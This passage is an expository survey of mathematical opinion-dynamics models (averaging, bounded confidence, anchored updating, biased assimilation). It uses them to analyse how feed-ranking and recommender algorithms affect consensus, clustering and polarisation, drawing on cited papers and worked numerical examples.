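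In this model, the split is permanent only if the ranker excludes every post from the other group. The split is still permanent when the feed has room for 18 posts, but with room for 19, every reader sees one opposing post and the gap halves in about six rounds. If ranking errors cause one in 100 of the posts shown to come from the other group, the gap halves in 34 rounds.

### Why rare opposing posts are enough

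The soft ranker ends in agreement because its weights, though small, never fall below a fixed minimum. A general theorem covers this case. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*, credit its original version to Tsitsiklis's doctoral thesis, *Problems in decentralized decision making and computation* (1985). The weights may change in every round, for any reason, as long as three conditions hold:

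- Everyone always gives their own opinion at least some fixed weight α.
- Every other weight is either zero or at least α.
- For some number of rounds B, the links that carry weight during each successive block of B rounds together connect everyone to everyone else, directly or through others.

All opinions then converge to a single value.

If people keep some weight on their own opinion, the soft ranker meets these conditions on any strongly connected follow network. Averaging never widens the range of opinions, so two people who start at most 1 apart stay at most 1 apart. The attention factor k then never drops below exp(−5), about 0.0067, so no link disappears. This holds for any starting opinions on the scale from 0 to 1, not just for two uniform groups.

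*Heterophilious dynamics enhances consensus* (Motsch and Tadmor, 2013) gives a matching result on speed for a continuous-time model in which everyone can influence everyone else. Disagreement shrinks exponentially, at a guaranteed rate proportional to the smallest value of the influence function over the initial range of opinions. A ranker that cuts this minimum to a tenth also cuts the guaranteed rate to a tenth. *Consensus of Multi-agent Systems Under State-dependent Information Transmission* (Jing, Zheng and Wang, 2014) covers fixed networks on which influence fades with the distance between opinions but never vanishes. It proves consensus under a limit on either how fast influence fades or what the initial opinions are.

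The conditions don't require opposing posts in every round. A feed could hide the other side for a month at a time, provided the wait has some upper limit. Without a limit, people may never agree, even if everybody keeps hearing from everybody else. *Convergence in Multiagent Coordination, Consensus, and Flocking* (Blondel, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2005) describes three people with opinions 0, 0 and 1. The first person listens to the third until their opinion is almost 1. The third then listens to the second until their opinion is almost 0. One person is again near 1 and two are near 0, so the group is about as divided as before. If the three keep switching roles, and each spell of listening brings the two opinions closer together than the last did, they never agree.

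Moreau's *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems* relaxes the condition on connections in two ways. It is enough if, within every period of some fixed length, at least one person's opinion can reach everyone else. If all influence runs both ways, this period can grow without limit, as long as the links still to come always connect the whole population. Many platforms have one-way follow links, so the limit on the period matters for their feeds.

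The minimum weight also matters, because a network can stay connected while its links become too weak to produce agreement. Motsch and Tadmor construct an example with five people whose opinions are symmetrical around 0. One person is at 0, and each side has one person slightly less than 1 away from 0 and another slightly more than 1 away. Influence falls smoothly to zero at a distance of 1. From a carefully chosen starting point, the pairs on either side settle at −1 and 1 while the middle person stays at 0. At every moment, a chain of people less than 1 apart links all five, but the influence along it fades too fast to bring them to agreement. Any slight disturbance would move them off this path, so a real population is unlikely to follow it.

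### When distant opinions have no influence

Under bounded confidence, people are influenced only by opinions within a set distance ε of their own, so k is 1 up to ε and 0 beyond it. In one of the two standard versions, by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, everyone simultaneously adopts the average of all opinions within ε, including their own. In the other, by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, two people meet at random in each step, and their opinions move closer together if they are within ε of each other.

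If ε is 0.5, two uniform groups that start 1 apart never move, while two that start 0.4 apart converge as though there were no ranking. Convergence can also depend on whether anyone holds an opinion in between. Suppose three people at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule with the same ε. They move to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 after one round, and all reach 0.4 after the next. Without the middle person, the other two would stay at 0 and 0.8 forever.

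*A Stabilization Theorem for Dynamics of Continuous Opinions* (Lorenz, 2007) proves a general result that covers both models. It requires that people give some weight to their own opinion, that influence is mutual, and that positive weights stay above a fixed minimum, but not that the population stays connected. Under these conditions, people eventually separate into groups that no longer influence one another, and the members of each group come to agree. Consensus is the case with only one group. Lorenz explains that without mutual influence, an open-minded person between two narrow-minded ones may move back and forth forever, which can happen when follow links are one-way.

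*On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity (Extended version)* (Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis, 2008) proves that opinions in the Hegselmann–Krause model settle after finitely many rounds into clusters at least ε apart. Once a gap of ε opens between neighbouring opinions, it is permanent. Everyone below the gap averages only opinions from below it, so the highest of those opinions can't rise. For the same reason, the lowest opinion above the gap can't fall.

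In simulations, the clusters usually end up more than 2ε apart. When Blondel and colleagues started with evenly spaced opinions, more than one cluster formed only if the initial range was more than about 5.1ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of about 0.2 is enough for consensus, so people can ignore most of the spectrum and still end up agreeing.

Clusters form in these models because people with similar opinions draw together quickly and leave gaps behind them. Motsch and Tadmor show that weakening this attraction can prevent the gaps. They simulated 100 people with opinions spread between 0 and 10, who listened equally to everyone within a distance of 1, and four clusters formed. When they reran the simulation from the same starting opinions but cut the influence of people less than about 0.7 apart by 90%, everyone reached consensus. People now responded more to those near the limit of what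 they would accept, which kept the group connected. Ranking by agreement instead strengthens the influence of the closest opinions. The simulations suggest that a feed meant to keep a population together should favour the most distant posts that readers will still take seriously.

The feed that shows the ten closest posts has a cutoff based on a fixed number of posts instead of a fixed distance. *Modeling limited attention in opinion dynamics by topological interactions* (Ceragioli, Frasca and Rossi, 2020) studies a continuous-time version in which people respond only to the K closest opinions in the whole population. If the population is divided into groups of at least K + 1 people, and everyone within a group shares the same opinion, the division persists. Consensus is guaranteed in populations of up to 2K + 1 people, because the two most extreme members always both listen to at least one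 of the same people. When K is 10, the guarantee covers at most 21 people.

These clusters resist outside influence better than those of bounded confidence. Under bounded confidence, a newcomer whose opinion is within reach of two clusters can make them merge. When people attend only to the K closest opinions, members of a cluster already have enough people who agree with them exactly, so they never notice the newcomer. The same mechanism limits the effect of unusual readers in the example with 20 accounts. Someone who follows nine accounts on their own side and eleven on the other sees one opposing post in ten and moves a tenth of the way toward the other side's opinion. Their own posts are now further from their side's opinion, so the ranker hides them from any follower who has ten closer posts to read, and the other side's influence spreads no further.

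Ceragioli and colleagues show that under such a rule, a suitable small disturbance can split any cluster of 2K + 2 or more people into two lasting clusters, even if the whole population had agreed. With a K of 10, 11 people at 0.500 and 11 at 0.501 would remain apart forever, though their opinions are too close to make them opposing camps.

### Biased selection among readers with limited tolerance

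In bounded-confidence models, the same equation describes a ranker that hides posts far from a reader's opinion and a reader who ignores those posts. To separate the two effects, a model needs to hold readers' tolerance fixed and vary which posts they see.

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, added a preference for partners with similar opinions to Deffuant's model. They simulated 500 people with random initial opinions between 0 and 1. In each step, the program picks one person at random, then chooses a partner with probability proportional to d^(−γ), where d is the distance between their opinions. If the two are within ε of each other, both adopt the midpoint. The strength of the bias is γ. When γ is 0, every partner is equally likely. When γ is 1, someone 0.1 away is five times as likely to be chosen as someone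 0.5 away, and when γ is 1.6, about 13 times as likely.

The outcome depends on both tolerance and bias. Sîrbu and colleagues averaged the number of clusters over 100 runs, weighting clusters by size so that very small ones hardly count.

| Tolerance ε | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | two clusters | number rises towards three |
| 0.32 | one cluster | splitting begins before γ = 1; close to two clusters at γ = 1.6 |
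| 0.35 | one cluster | splitting begins at about γ = 1.3 |
| above 0.4 | one cluster | one cluster, but later |

At a tolerance of 0.32 or 0.35, a strong enough bias divides a population that would otherwise stay undivided. At 0.2, the population is already divided without the bias, which adds to the division. Near the point where the outcome changes, chance affects the result. With ε at 0.32 and γ at 1.1, two clusters coexist for a while before merging in some runs and never merge in others.

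Even when the population still reaches consensus, it takes much longer. With ε at 0.4, the number of interactions needed grows roughly like exp(γ^3.4), so a γ of 1 multiplies the time by 2.7 and a γ of 1.6 multiplies it by about 140. Convergence slows because each meeting reduces the population's total disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two people's opinions, and biased selection mostly pairs people who already nearly agree.

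Sîrbu and colleagues also removed the tolerance limit by setting ε to 1. The population then always reached a single cluster, though very slowly when the bias was strong, which is the same pattern as with the soft ranker. The lasting clusters in their model therefore depend on both readers who reject distant opinions and a ranker that favours close ones. The bias draws similar people into tight groups before the groups can approach each other, and once the groups are more than ε apart, further meetings between them have no effect.

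Consensus required more tolerance when the initial opinions had a gap around the middle of the scale, and bias raised the requirement further. Smaller populations also split more easily, probably because their opinions are more thinly spread at the start.

The model differs from a feed in important ways. Both people change their opinions when they meet, whereas someone who posts usually doesn't know who has read the post. In the main simulations, anyone can also meet anyone else, with no follow links to limit them. Sîrbu and colleagues also tried an artificial network in which a few people have very many links. The results hardly changed when each new member joined with five links, but more clusters appeared when each joined with only one.

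Later work with more realistic starting conditions has produced a contrary result. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* extends the model with media outlets and tolerance limits that differ between people. It applies this version to a network of Italian Twitter users who argued during the Euro 2020 football tournament about players taking the knee, starting from their actual links and opinions. In this simulation, algorithmic bias made the discussion less polarised. The reversal can't be attributed to the real network alone, because the extended model also has several other new features. Still, a result for randomly spread opinions may not carry over to a controversy already under way.

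*On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) studies a different intervention, in which a platform steers all users towards one target opinion and influence between users fades smoothly with distance. When the steering is weak, the only resting point is consensus. As the steering gets stronger, the system passes a type of threshold at which new resting points suddenly appear. A recommender may therefore change the possible outcomes abruptly even when neither the readers nor the ranker applies a sharp cutoff.

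### No new extremes

Averaging cannot produce an opinion outside the existing range. Let m be the lowest opinion in some round. Everyone's next opinion is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least m, so it is also at least m. The lowest opinion therefore never falls, and by the same reasoning the highest never rises.

This argument requires only that the weights are not negative and sum to one, so it holds however they change, whether or not they depend on opinions, and whoever chooses them. If opinions start between 0.3 and 0.7, an operator who reset every weight in every round to create extremists still could not move anyone to 0.8. Motsch and Tadmor state the result for several issues at once. For example, if everyone's views on tax and immigration start on a line from left-wing on both to right-wing on both, averaging never produces someone who is left-wing on one and right-wing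 on the other.

However, agreement ranking can sharpen divisions within the existing range of opinions. Suppose opinions start evenly spread and then form two clusters, at 0.25 and 0.75. Someone who began at 0.45 has moved away from the centre, which is now empty, but nobody holds a more extreme view than the most extreme ones at the start.

Sîrbu and colleagues report that bias increases polarisation, which they measure by the average distance between pairs of people at the end of a run. This distance is larger with bias than without it, but they also prove that total distance falls in every meeting that changes anyone's opinion. Opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so two equal clusters that form from them can end up at most two thirds apart. The recommender therefore makes disagreement persist but does not polarise people, who end up closer together than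 they were at the start, though further apart than they would have been without the bias.

Other averaging processes can increase some measures of division without widening the range. Blondel and colleagues note that the variance of opinions can occasionally rise in Krause's model. The gap between party means can also grow if the more extreme members of each party have more influence. Suppose half of the left is at 0 and half at 0.4, while half of the right is at 1 and half at 0.6. The party means are 0.6 apart. If the moderates read only their own party's most extreme members, and those members read only one another, the moderates end up at 0 and 1 and the gap grows to 1. Agreement ranking by itself works against this, because it shows moderates the posts of other moderates first. The gap could still grow if the extreme members post so much more than everyone else that they fill the feed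 anyway.

The limit on extremes is therefore much weaker for a whole country than for a group that a ranker has cut off from everyone else. In any large population, a few people already hold the most extreme positions on the scale, and averaging can in principle move many others to those positions. But if the members of an isolated group start between 0.5 and 0.7 and end up at 0.9, something other than averaging must have moved them.

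## Users who hold on to their initial views

In DeGroot's model, people gradually forget where they started. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed a model in which they never quite do. In every round, each person keeps some weight on their initial opinion and puts the rest on the average of what they now see:

x(t+1) = (1 − α) s + α W x(t).

The list s holds the initial opinions, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The rule is DeGroot updating if α is 1, and anchored updating if α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0, nobody's opinion ever changes. An initial opinion stands for what someone would think without social influence, perhaps because of their religion or where they grew up.

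Disagreement now lasts even without a recommender. Suppose everybody agreed on some value c. In the next round, person i would hold (1 − α)s_i + αc, which equals c only if their initial view s_i was also c. So agreement can't last unless everybody agreed at the start. Opinions still settle, even on networks where pure averaging would cycle forever. Each final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones, so nobody ends up outside the initial range. Since these users stay divided even on an unranked feed, the effect of ranking should be measured by how much division it adds.

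### The lasting gap between two groups

Take the earlier network of two equal groups with 90 per cent of links inside them, so that h is 0.8. Averaging alone would multiply the gap between the groups by h each round. The anchor restores part of the initial gap:

gap(t+1) = (1 − α) gap(0) + α h gap(t).

The gap stops changing when both sides of the equation hold the same value, which gives

lasting gap = (1 − α) / (1 − αh) × gap(0).

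With α at 0.9, this is 0.1/0.28, or about 36 per cent of the initial gap. The gap approaches this value quickly, with the remaining distance shrinking by 28 per cent a round. In repeated surveys, the gap would fall for a while and then level off, whereas under pure averaging it would keep falling by the same proportion each round.

If c is the share of attention that goes to the other group, then h is 1 − 2c, and the formula becomes

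lasting gap = (1 − α) / ((1 − α) + 2αc) × gap(0).

How far apart the two sides end up depends on how c, the share of posts a user sees from the other side, compares with the weight users give their initial opinions. If one post in 100 comes from the other side, pure averaging still ends in agreement, but when users hold on to their initial views, 85 per cent of the original gap remains.

If the groups start at 0 and 1 and the feed uses the soft ranker from the previous section, k(d) = exp(−5d), the ranker's effect and the gap between the groups depend on each other, so they have to be solved together. At a gap of 0.36, the ranker raises effective homophily to 0.96, which would sustain a gap of 0.75. At that wider gap, the ranker would sustain a gap of 0.96, and repeating the calculation shows that the gap settles at about 0.99. The same ranker only delayed agreement under pure averaging,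 but here it preserves nearly the whole initial division. Hiding every opposing post would preserve only slightly more, the full gap of 1.

| Weight on initial opinion (1 − α) | Lasting gap, unranked | Lasting gap, soft ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 36% | 99% |
| 1.8% | 8% | 86% or 16% |
| 1% | 5% | 6% |

The ranker adds little when people are so stubborn that they would stay divided without it, or so open that even rare opposing posts bring them together. In the third row, the outcome depends on when the ranker starts. If it runs from the beginning, when the groups are far apart, the gap settles at 86 per cent. If it starts after the population has settled on an unranked feed, the groups are already close enough to see each other's posts, and the gap grows only to 16 per cent.

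Switching on a ranker can therefore polarise an anchored population. In the second row, the gap would grow from 36 to 99 per cent of its initial size. But the ranker only lets people return to views they already had.

### A platform that reduces visible disagreement

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, asked what a platform would do to such a population if it tried to show people posts they agree with. (The paper appeared at a conference the next year as *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization*.) In their version of anchored updating, a person's initial opinion counts as much as one contact:

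x_i(t+1) = (s_i + Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)) / (1 + d_i),

where d_i is the total weight of person i's links. Someone with nine contacts of weight 1 has an α of 0.9, and someone with 99 has an α of 0.99. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Polarisation is the sum of squared distances from the average opinion, and disagreement is the network disagreement index.

The users and a "network administrator" take turns. The users update until their opinions settle. The administrator then changes the link weights to make disagreement as small as possible, given those opinions, and the users update again. Without limits, the administrator would set every weight to zero, since people who see nobody disagree with nobody. Chitra and Musco therefore impose two constraints:

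- Each person's total link weight stays the same, so nobody spends less time on the platform.
- The overall change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in weight, is at most a fraction ε of the same measure for the original weights.

Each turn lowers the sum of disagreement and "internal conflict", the squared distance between people's current and initial views. The process therefore converges, though not necessarily to the lowest possible sum.

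Chitra and Musco ran it on two small networks. One has 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi assembly elections, with 3,638 links. The other has 556 people who posted in Reddit's politics forum, with 8,969 links. When ε was 0.5, polarisation rose about 60-fold on the Twitter network and about 700-fold on the Reddit network.

These factors reflect the low starting point as much as the platform's effect. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco, 2021) proves that polarisation in this model cannot exceed that of the initial opinions. A 700-fold rise therefore requires polarisation without the administrator to be at most 1/700 of its initial level, which puts the typical distance from the average below 4 per cent of what it was initially. The Reddit users average 32 links each, so if every link has weight 1, a typical user puts only about 3 per cent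 of their weight on their initial view. The model therefore brings users almost to agreement before the administrator moves them apart again.

An ε of 0.5 is not a small change either. In a network where everyone has a tenth of their links in the other group, an ε of one third is enough for an administrator to cut every link between the groups and spread the weight of those links evenly over the remaining ones.

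The data also reflect users' feeds less directly than the platforms' names suggest. Two people are linked in the Reddit network if they had both posted in at least two of the same other forums, so they may never have read each other's posts. Chitra and Musco inferred users' initial opinions by scoring the sentiment of their posts, treating each user's average score as a settled opinion, and working backwards through the model.

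On the Reddit network, the administrator also increased the disagreement it was meant to reduce whenever ε was below 0.7. The two-group case suggests why. If g is the lasting gap as a fraction of the initial one, disagreement in this model is proportional to g(1 − g). It is low near consensus and near complete separation, where people with opposing views have no contact, and it peaks in between. A network that starts near consensus moves towards this peak as the administrator begins to separate people. The administrator doesn't account for this because it chooses the weights as if opinions would stay fixed.

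### Why agreement can be fragile

Chitra and Musco explain the sensitivity with a theorem about the islands model with two groups of n people, who start at −1 and 1. Let p be the link probability inside groups and q the probability across them, which is no higher than p. For large n, with a probability of at least 97 per cent, polarisation lies within constant factors of

2n / (1 + 2nq)².

The theorem applies when the expected number of cross-group contacts per person, nq, is at least one and p is somewhat above the level at which groups hold together. In the averaged version of the network, the formula is exact and the lasting gap is 1/(1 + 2nq) of the initial gap. This is the earlier two-group formula with the initial opinion counted as one contact.

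The gap between the groups' opinions shrinks to 5 per cent of its initial size if each person has ten contacts in the other group, but only to 33 per cent if each has one, and polarisation is then 49 times as high. Chitra and Musco call the ten-contact case "fragile consensus" because removing a few links per person is enough to end it, even if the platform picks the links at random.

The number of contacts inside a group doesn't appear in the formula. Extra like-minded contacts reduce the share of attention that goes to the other side, but they reduce the weight on the initial opinion in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. They cancel only because the initial opinion counts as exactly one contact. If people instead keep a tenth of their weight on it however much they read, extra like-minded contacts widen the gap.

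The proposed remedy adds a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of all squared link weights to the administrator's objective. For a fixed total weight, this sum is smallest when the weight is spread evenly, so the penalty discourages the platform from concentrating a user's attention on a few people. With the penalty, polarisation rose by at most 4 per cent on either network, whatever the value of ε. Disagreement rose by at most 5 per cent, which Chitra and Musco present as a small drawback for the platform. But wherever disagreement rose at all, the platform would have served its own aim better by leaving the weights alone.

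### Changing a few links at a time

Bhalla and colleagues replace the administrator who sees the whole network with small, local changes. In each step, 10 per cent of the removable links disappear, and links between people who disagree more are more likely to be removed. The same number of new links then form between people who share a contact, as they would if a platform suggested friends of friends. Usually, a random 5 per cent of links are permanent, to represent ties with family or colleagues.

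In simulations on random and real networks, polarisation rose substantially only when people dropped contacts they disagreed with and the platform suggested friends of friends. It rose very slowly when new links formed at random instead, and hardly changed when the platform suggested friends of friends but people dropped contacts at random. Random new links keep reconnecting the two sides, whereas friends of friends increasingly come from a person's own side as the sides separate.

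Without permanent links, the network broke into many pieces and people returned almost to their initial views. Permanent links limited the rise in polarisation and kept the network in one piece. In random networks of 1,000 people, polarisation began to fall once people had more than about 30 contacts each, because nearly everyone was then a friend of a friend and the suggestions were close to random. Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla (2023) described the model as highly stylised in a talk.

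One of their proofs helps explain the pattern. Adding a link between two people whose current opinions differ by δ lowers the sum of polarisation and disagreement by at least δ²/3 and at most δ², and removing such a link raises the sum by at least δ². So replacing a link with one between people who disagree less raises the sum if the old difference is at least about 1.3 times the new one.

Zhou, Garimella and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, object to editing the network directly, because timeline algorithms don't work that way. They leave the follow network unchanged and add a second layer of links based on what the timeline shows. If half of a reader's timeline is about football and one author wrote a tenth of the football posts shown, that author gets 5 per cent of the reader's timeline through football. Their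 method then makes small changes to the mix of topics in each timeline to reduce the sum of polarisation and disagreement. They also released data on the opinions of more than 27,000 users of X. The largest previous public dataset covered fewer than 550 people.

This is closer to how a platform operates, but the model's assumptions guarantee a favourable result. The timeline keeps the existing links and adds new ones, and Bhalla and colleagues prove that adding links always lowers the sum, so a timeline in this model can never leave the sum higher than it would be without one. Chitra and Musco's administrator can raise it because each person's total link weight is fixed, so giving more weight to one side leaves less for the other. The fixed total seems the better assumption for a feed, since people have limited time to read.

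Someone could also steer a population's opinions by adding links to its network. *Rewiring the Majority* (2026) studies how to move the median opinion this way and proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Success depends on the network's structure, where people with different opinions are in it, and how open they are to influence.

### Recommendations as an outside influence

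Several models from 2026 keep the links between users fixed and treat the recommendation as a separate influence on each user. The platform shows user i a post with stance u_i, and the user's opinion responds to both the post and their contacts' opinions.

The simplest recommender mirrors users by setting u_i to their current opinion. If recommended posts make up a share r of what people see and their contacts' posts make up the rest, the influence matrix W becomes (1 − r)W + rI, where I is the matrix that gives each person full weight on themselves. Mirroring therefore has the same effect as adding weight to one's own current opinion. For two groups, it raises h to (1 − r)h + r, so an h of 0.8 becomes 0.9 when r is one half. Under pure averaging, the gap between the groups still closes, but it takes 6.6 rounds to halve instead of 3.1. Under anchored updating with α at 0.9, the lasting gap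 grows from 36 to 53 per cent.

The lasting gap grows because the mirrored posts reduce the weight a user gives to contacts but not the weight on the user's initial view. If they reduced both weights in proportion, users would reach the same final opinions as without the mirrored posts, but more slowly.

A recommender meant to move users towards a target opinion can fail if its recommendations are too far from their current views. *On personal recommendations in social networks* adds such a recommender to DeGroot updating. Opinions range from −1 to 1, and a recommendation has less influence the further it is from the user's view. At one setting in the paper, a second stable outcome appears at a recommendation of 0.78. If everyone starts at 0, the equations imply that a constant recommendation of 0.7 eventually brings them all to 0.7, but one of 0.9 leaves them stuck at about 0.05. This is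 partly due to a questionable assumption that a rejected recommendation pulls the user towards 0 instead of leaving their opinion unchanged.

In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) add creators who adapt to their audiences. Each user's opinion depends on their initial view, their contacts and a recommended creator. If each user keeps the same creator, everyone's opinions settle, and the more weight users give to recommended content, the less their contacts influence the result. A "greedy" recommender always picks the creator whose opinion is closest to the user's. Schüepp and colleagues prove that under this recommender, if users have no contacts and creators never change, each user stays with one creator and moves steadily closer to that creator's opinion.

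Their alternative matches users to the average opinion of the people who influence them through up to d links. In simulations with 600 users and 50 creators, the greedy recommender produced distinct clusters around creators. Setting d to 3 sharply reduced the clustering while keeping recommendations close to users' opinions. Setting it to 6 also reduced clustering, but recommendations were much further from users' opinions. The method works only if people have some contacts outside their own cluster, because otherwise the average is just the average opinion within the cluster.

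### When the platform's goal has no stable solution

In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) let the platform choose the recommendations that best serve a stated goal over an unlimited future. They build on an earlier model of a single user with no peer network. For one topic, each opinion changes continuously at the rate

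dx_i/dt = Σ_j w_ij (x_j − x_i) + a_i (s_i − x_i) + (u_i − x_i).

The three terms pull the user towards their contacts, their initial opinion and the recommendation. A mirroring recommender has no effect here, because its term is zero.

The platform earns engagement equal to a weight e times x_i u_i, the product of the user's opinion and the recommended stance. This rewards agreement, but it also rewards extremity. With neutral at 0, matching a user at 0.9 earns 81 times as much as matching one at 0.1. Against this, the platform counts several costs: opinions far from neutral (weight p), opinions far from where they would settle without steering (b), strong recommendations (r) and different recommendations for people who are linked. If the weights are the same for everyone, a sufficient condition for the system to settle is

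p + b > e² / (4r).

When this condition holds, a best policy exists and leads opinions to a single resting point. Suppose p + b and r are both 1. The condition then requires e to be below 2. If e is 3, the platform gains 3 and loses 2 when a user and a recommendation are both at 1. When both are at 10, it gains 300 and loses 200. Because the opinion scale has no end, the platform can always do better by moving people further out, so no best policy exists.

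*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, an extended version, adds a penalty for recommendations that differ from the user's current opinion. This penalty can help, but it is zero when the user's opinion and the recommendation drift outwards together. It therefore doesn't help if engagement outweighs the other penalties even when the recommendation matches the user's opinion.

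Mariano and Frasca construct five examples of what can go wrong when the condition fails. In one, the best policy is to recommend a stance more than twice as strong as the user's own, and opinions grow without limit because the platform's goal doesn't penalize that growth. In two others, a best policy exists but also lets some opinions grow without limit. In a fourth, no policy achieves the best possible score, though the platform can get ever closer to it by letting an opinion return to neutral more and more slowly. In the last, the method for calculating a policy fails because no constant correction can account for users' initial opinions.

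Opinions can become extreme without users splitting into two camps. In one example, ten users all influence one another. On one topic, their average opinion grows without limit while the differences between them stay bounded, so the whole group becomes extreme together.

A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), describes how to design recommenders that satisfy the stability condition and examines what they lose by using only information from a user's part of the network.

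These models assume that the platform knows everyone's opinion and can recommend any stance, however extreme. The second assumption lets opinions move beyond the range of users' initial opinions. On a single topic, if recommendations stayed within that range, everyone's modeled opinion would stay within it too, whatever the platform's goal. Mariano and Frasca describe adding limits on what a recommender can show as a necessary extension.

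## Users who become more extreme

Averaging cannot move opinions outside their starting range, so a model in which people become more extreme needs a different rule. Readers might interpret posts in light of what they already believe. Each post from a like-minded contact might push a reader further, so that influence adds up instead of averaging out. Or opponents might carry negative weight, so that their posts move readers' opinions further from theirs. The choice of rule matters for feeds because, under the last one, hiding opponents' posts keeps people's opinions closer together.

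### A biased reader

Dandekar and colleagues model biased assimilation, in which people give more weight to evidence that supports their present view. They treat an opinion x between 0 and 1 as a person's degree of support for one position, and 1 − x as their support for the opposite one. Let s be the average opinion of the person's contacts. If people give no separate weight to their own current opinion, the rule is

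x(t+1) = x^b s / (x^b s + (1 − x)^b (1 − s)),

where x on the right is the opinion in round t. The exponent b is the strength of the bias. When b is 0, the rule is DeGroot updating.

Suppose someone at 0.7 has contacts who are all at 0.6. With no bias, this person moves to 0.6. With b at 1, the support for one side is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the support for the other is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The new opinion is 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78, which is more extreme than any opinion previously held in the group.

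A b of 1 follows the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, in which odds of 7 to 3 combine with evidence of 6 to 4 to give odds of 42 to 12. This would be correct if the contacts' opinions were independent evidence, so a b of 1 needn't mean that people reason badly. The error comes from counting the same contacts again in every round.

When the evidence is evenly mixed, with s at 0.5, someone at 0.7 moves to 0.60 if b is 0.5, stays at 0.7 if b is 1, and moves to 0.84 if b is 2. The same balanced evidence makes people on both sides more extreme only if b is above 1.

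Dandekar and colleagues prove that if s never changes and b is above 1, people go to one extreme or the other, depending on which side of a threshold they start. If s is 0.6 and b is 2, the threshold is 0.4, so someone who starts at 0.45 ends at 1 and someone who starts at 0.35 ends at 0. With s still fixed but b below 1, everyone settles at the same point, which can still be more extreme than their surroundings. For example, that point is 0.69 if s is 0.6 and b is 0.5.

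### Two biased groups

Theorem 4 applies the rule to two groups of equal size. Everyone in one group starts at the same opinion above 0.5, everyone in the other starts equally far below it, and all have the same bias. Let r = ps/pd, the link probability inside groups divided by the link probability across them. The outcome depends on b and r:

- If b is at least 1, the groups move to 0 and 1, which is polarisation.
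- If b lies between 2/(r + 1) and 1, the groups settle at two different opinions short of the extremes, so disagreement lasts.
- If b is below 2/(r + 1), both groups reach 0.5.

When 10 per cent of links are across groups, r is 9 and the lower threshold is 0.2. A recommender that cuts cross-group exposure to 1 per cent raises r to 99 and lowers the threshold to 0.02. The table gives the final opinions of two groups that start at 0.4 and 0.6.

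| Bias b | 10% exposure to the other group | 1% exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both at 0.5 | both at 0.5, but later |
| 0.1 | both at 0.5 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 and 0.98 | almost 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The recommender makes the most difference when people are only slightly biased. When the bias b is 0.1, people who would otherwise agree become almost completely divided, whereas at 1 the groups split even without the recommender.

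The lower threshold, 2/(r + 1), equals 1 − h, where h is homophily as defined earlier. When both groups are close to the midpoint, averaging multiplies the gap between them by h, and the bias adds back b times the gap, so the gap shrinks if h + b is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With b at 0.1, the sum is 0.9 at 10 per cent exposure and 1.08 at 1 per cent.

In the middle case, the gap grows if the groups start closer together than their resting points and shrinks if they start further apart. The theorem also applies only if the groups start on opposite sides of the midpoint. If they start at 0.6 and 0.9 with b at 1, everyone's contacts lean the same way, and both groups end up agreeing on the extreme opinion of 1.

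### Three recommenders

Dandekar and colleagues also analyse three recommenders directly, using books instead of posts. Half the books are red and half are blue, representing the two sides of an issue, and a user's opinion is the share of their books that are red. An unbiased user accepts red and blue recommendations equally often. A biased user with 70 per cent red books accepts a red recommendation with probability 0.7 and a blue one with probability 0.3, which corresponds to b = 1.

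The recommenders don't use the colours. They work only from records of who owns what:

- SimpleSALSA picks one of the user's books at random, then a random owner of that book, then a random book belonging to that owner, and recommends it.
- SimpleICF picks one of the user's books at random. It then goes from that book to a random owner and on to one of the owner's books, many times over, and recommends the book it reaches most often.
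- SimplePPR repeats the whole of SimpleSALSA's walk many times, starting from the user each time, and recommends the book it reaches most often.

By the definition in the paper, a recommender polarises a user with mostly red books if the share of red among accepted recommendations is higher than the share the user already owns. For a user with 70 per cent red books, in a population whose tastes range evenly from all red to all blue, the formulas in the proofs give these shares:

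| Recommender | Red share accepted by an unbiased user | Red share accepted by a biased user |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleICF | 70% | 84% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% |

SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF therefore polarise only biased users (Theorem 6), while SimplePPR polarises unbiased ones too (Theorem 5).

The difference arises because SimplePPR recommends the single most relevant book. SimpleSALSA and SimplePPR take the same walk, which ends at a red book 57 per cent of the time for this user. SimpleSALSA recommends the book where the walk ends, so 43 per cent of its recommendations are blue. Under SimplePPR, each red book gets slightly more visits than each blue one, so the most visited book is always red, even for a user with 51 per cent red books. SimpleICF also picks the most relevant book, but only after choosing one of the user's own books at random. The recommended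 book has the same colour as the chosen book, so the recommendations preserve the user's existing mix.

If a feed showed the ten highest-scoring books under SimplePPR, all ten would be red. Drawing books at random in proportion to their scores would avoid this.

The theorems hold in the limit of infinitely many users and books. In a small catalogue, chance differences in popularity could outweigh a slight lean. The model also equates owning a book with agreeing with it. SimplePPR is consistent with the earlier result that averaging creates no new extremes, because the catalogue already contains both extremes and the recommender only moves users towards one of them.

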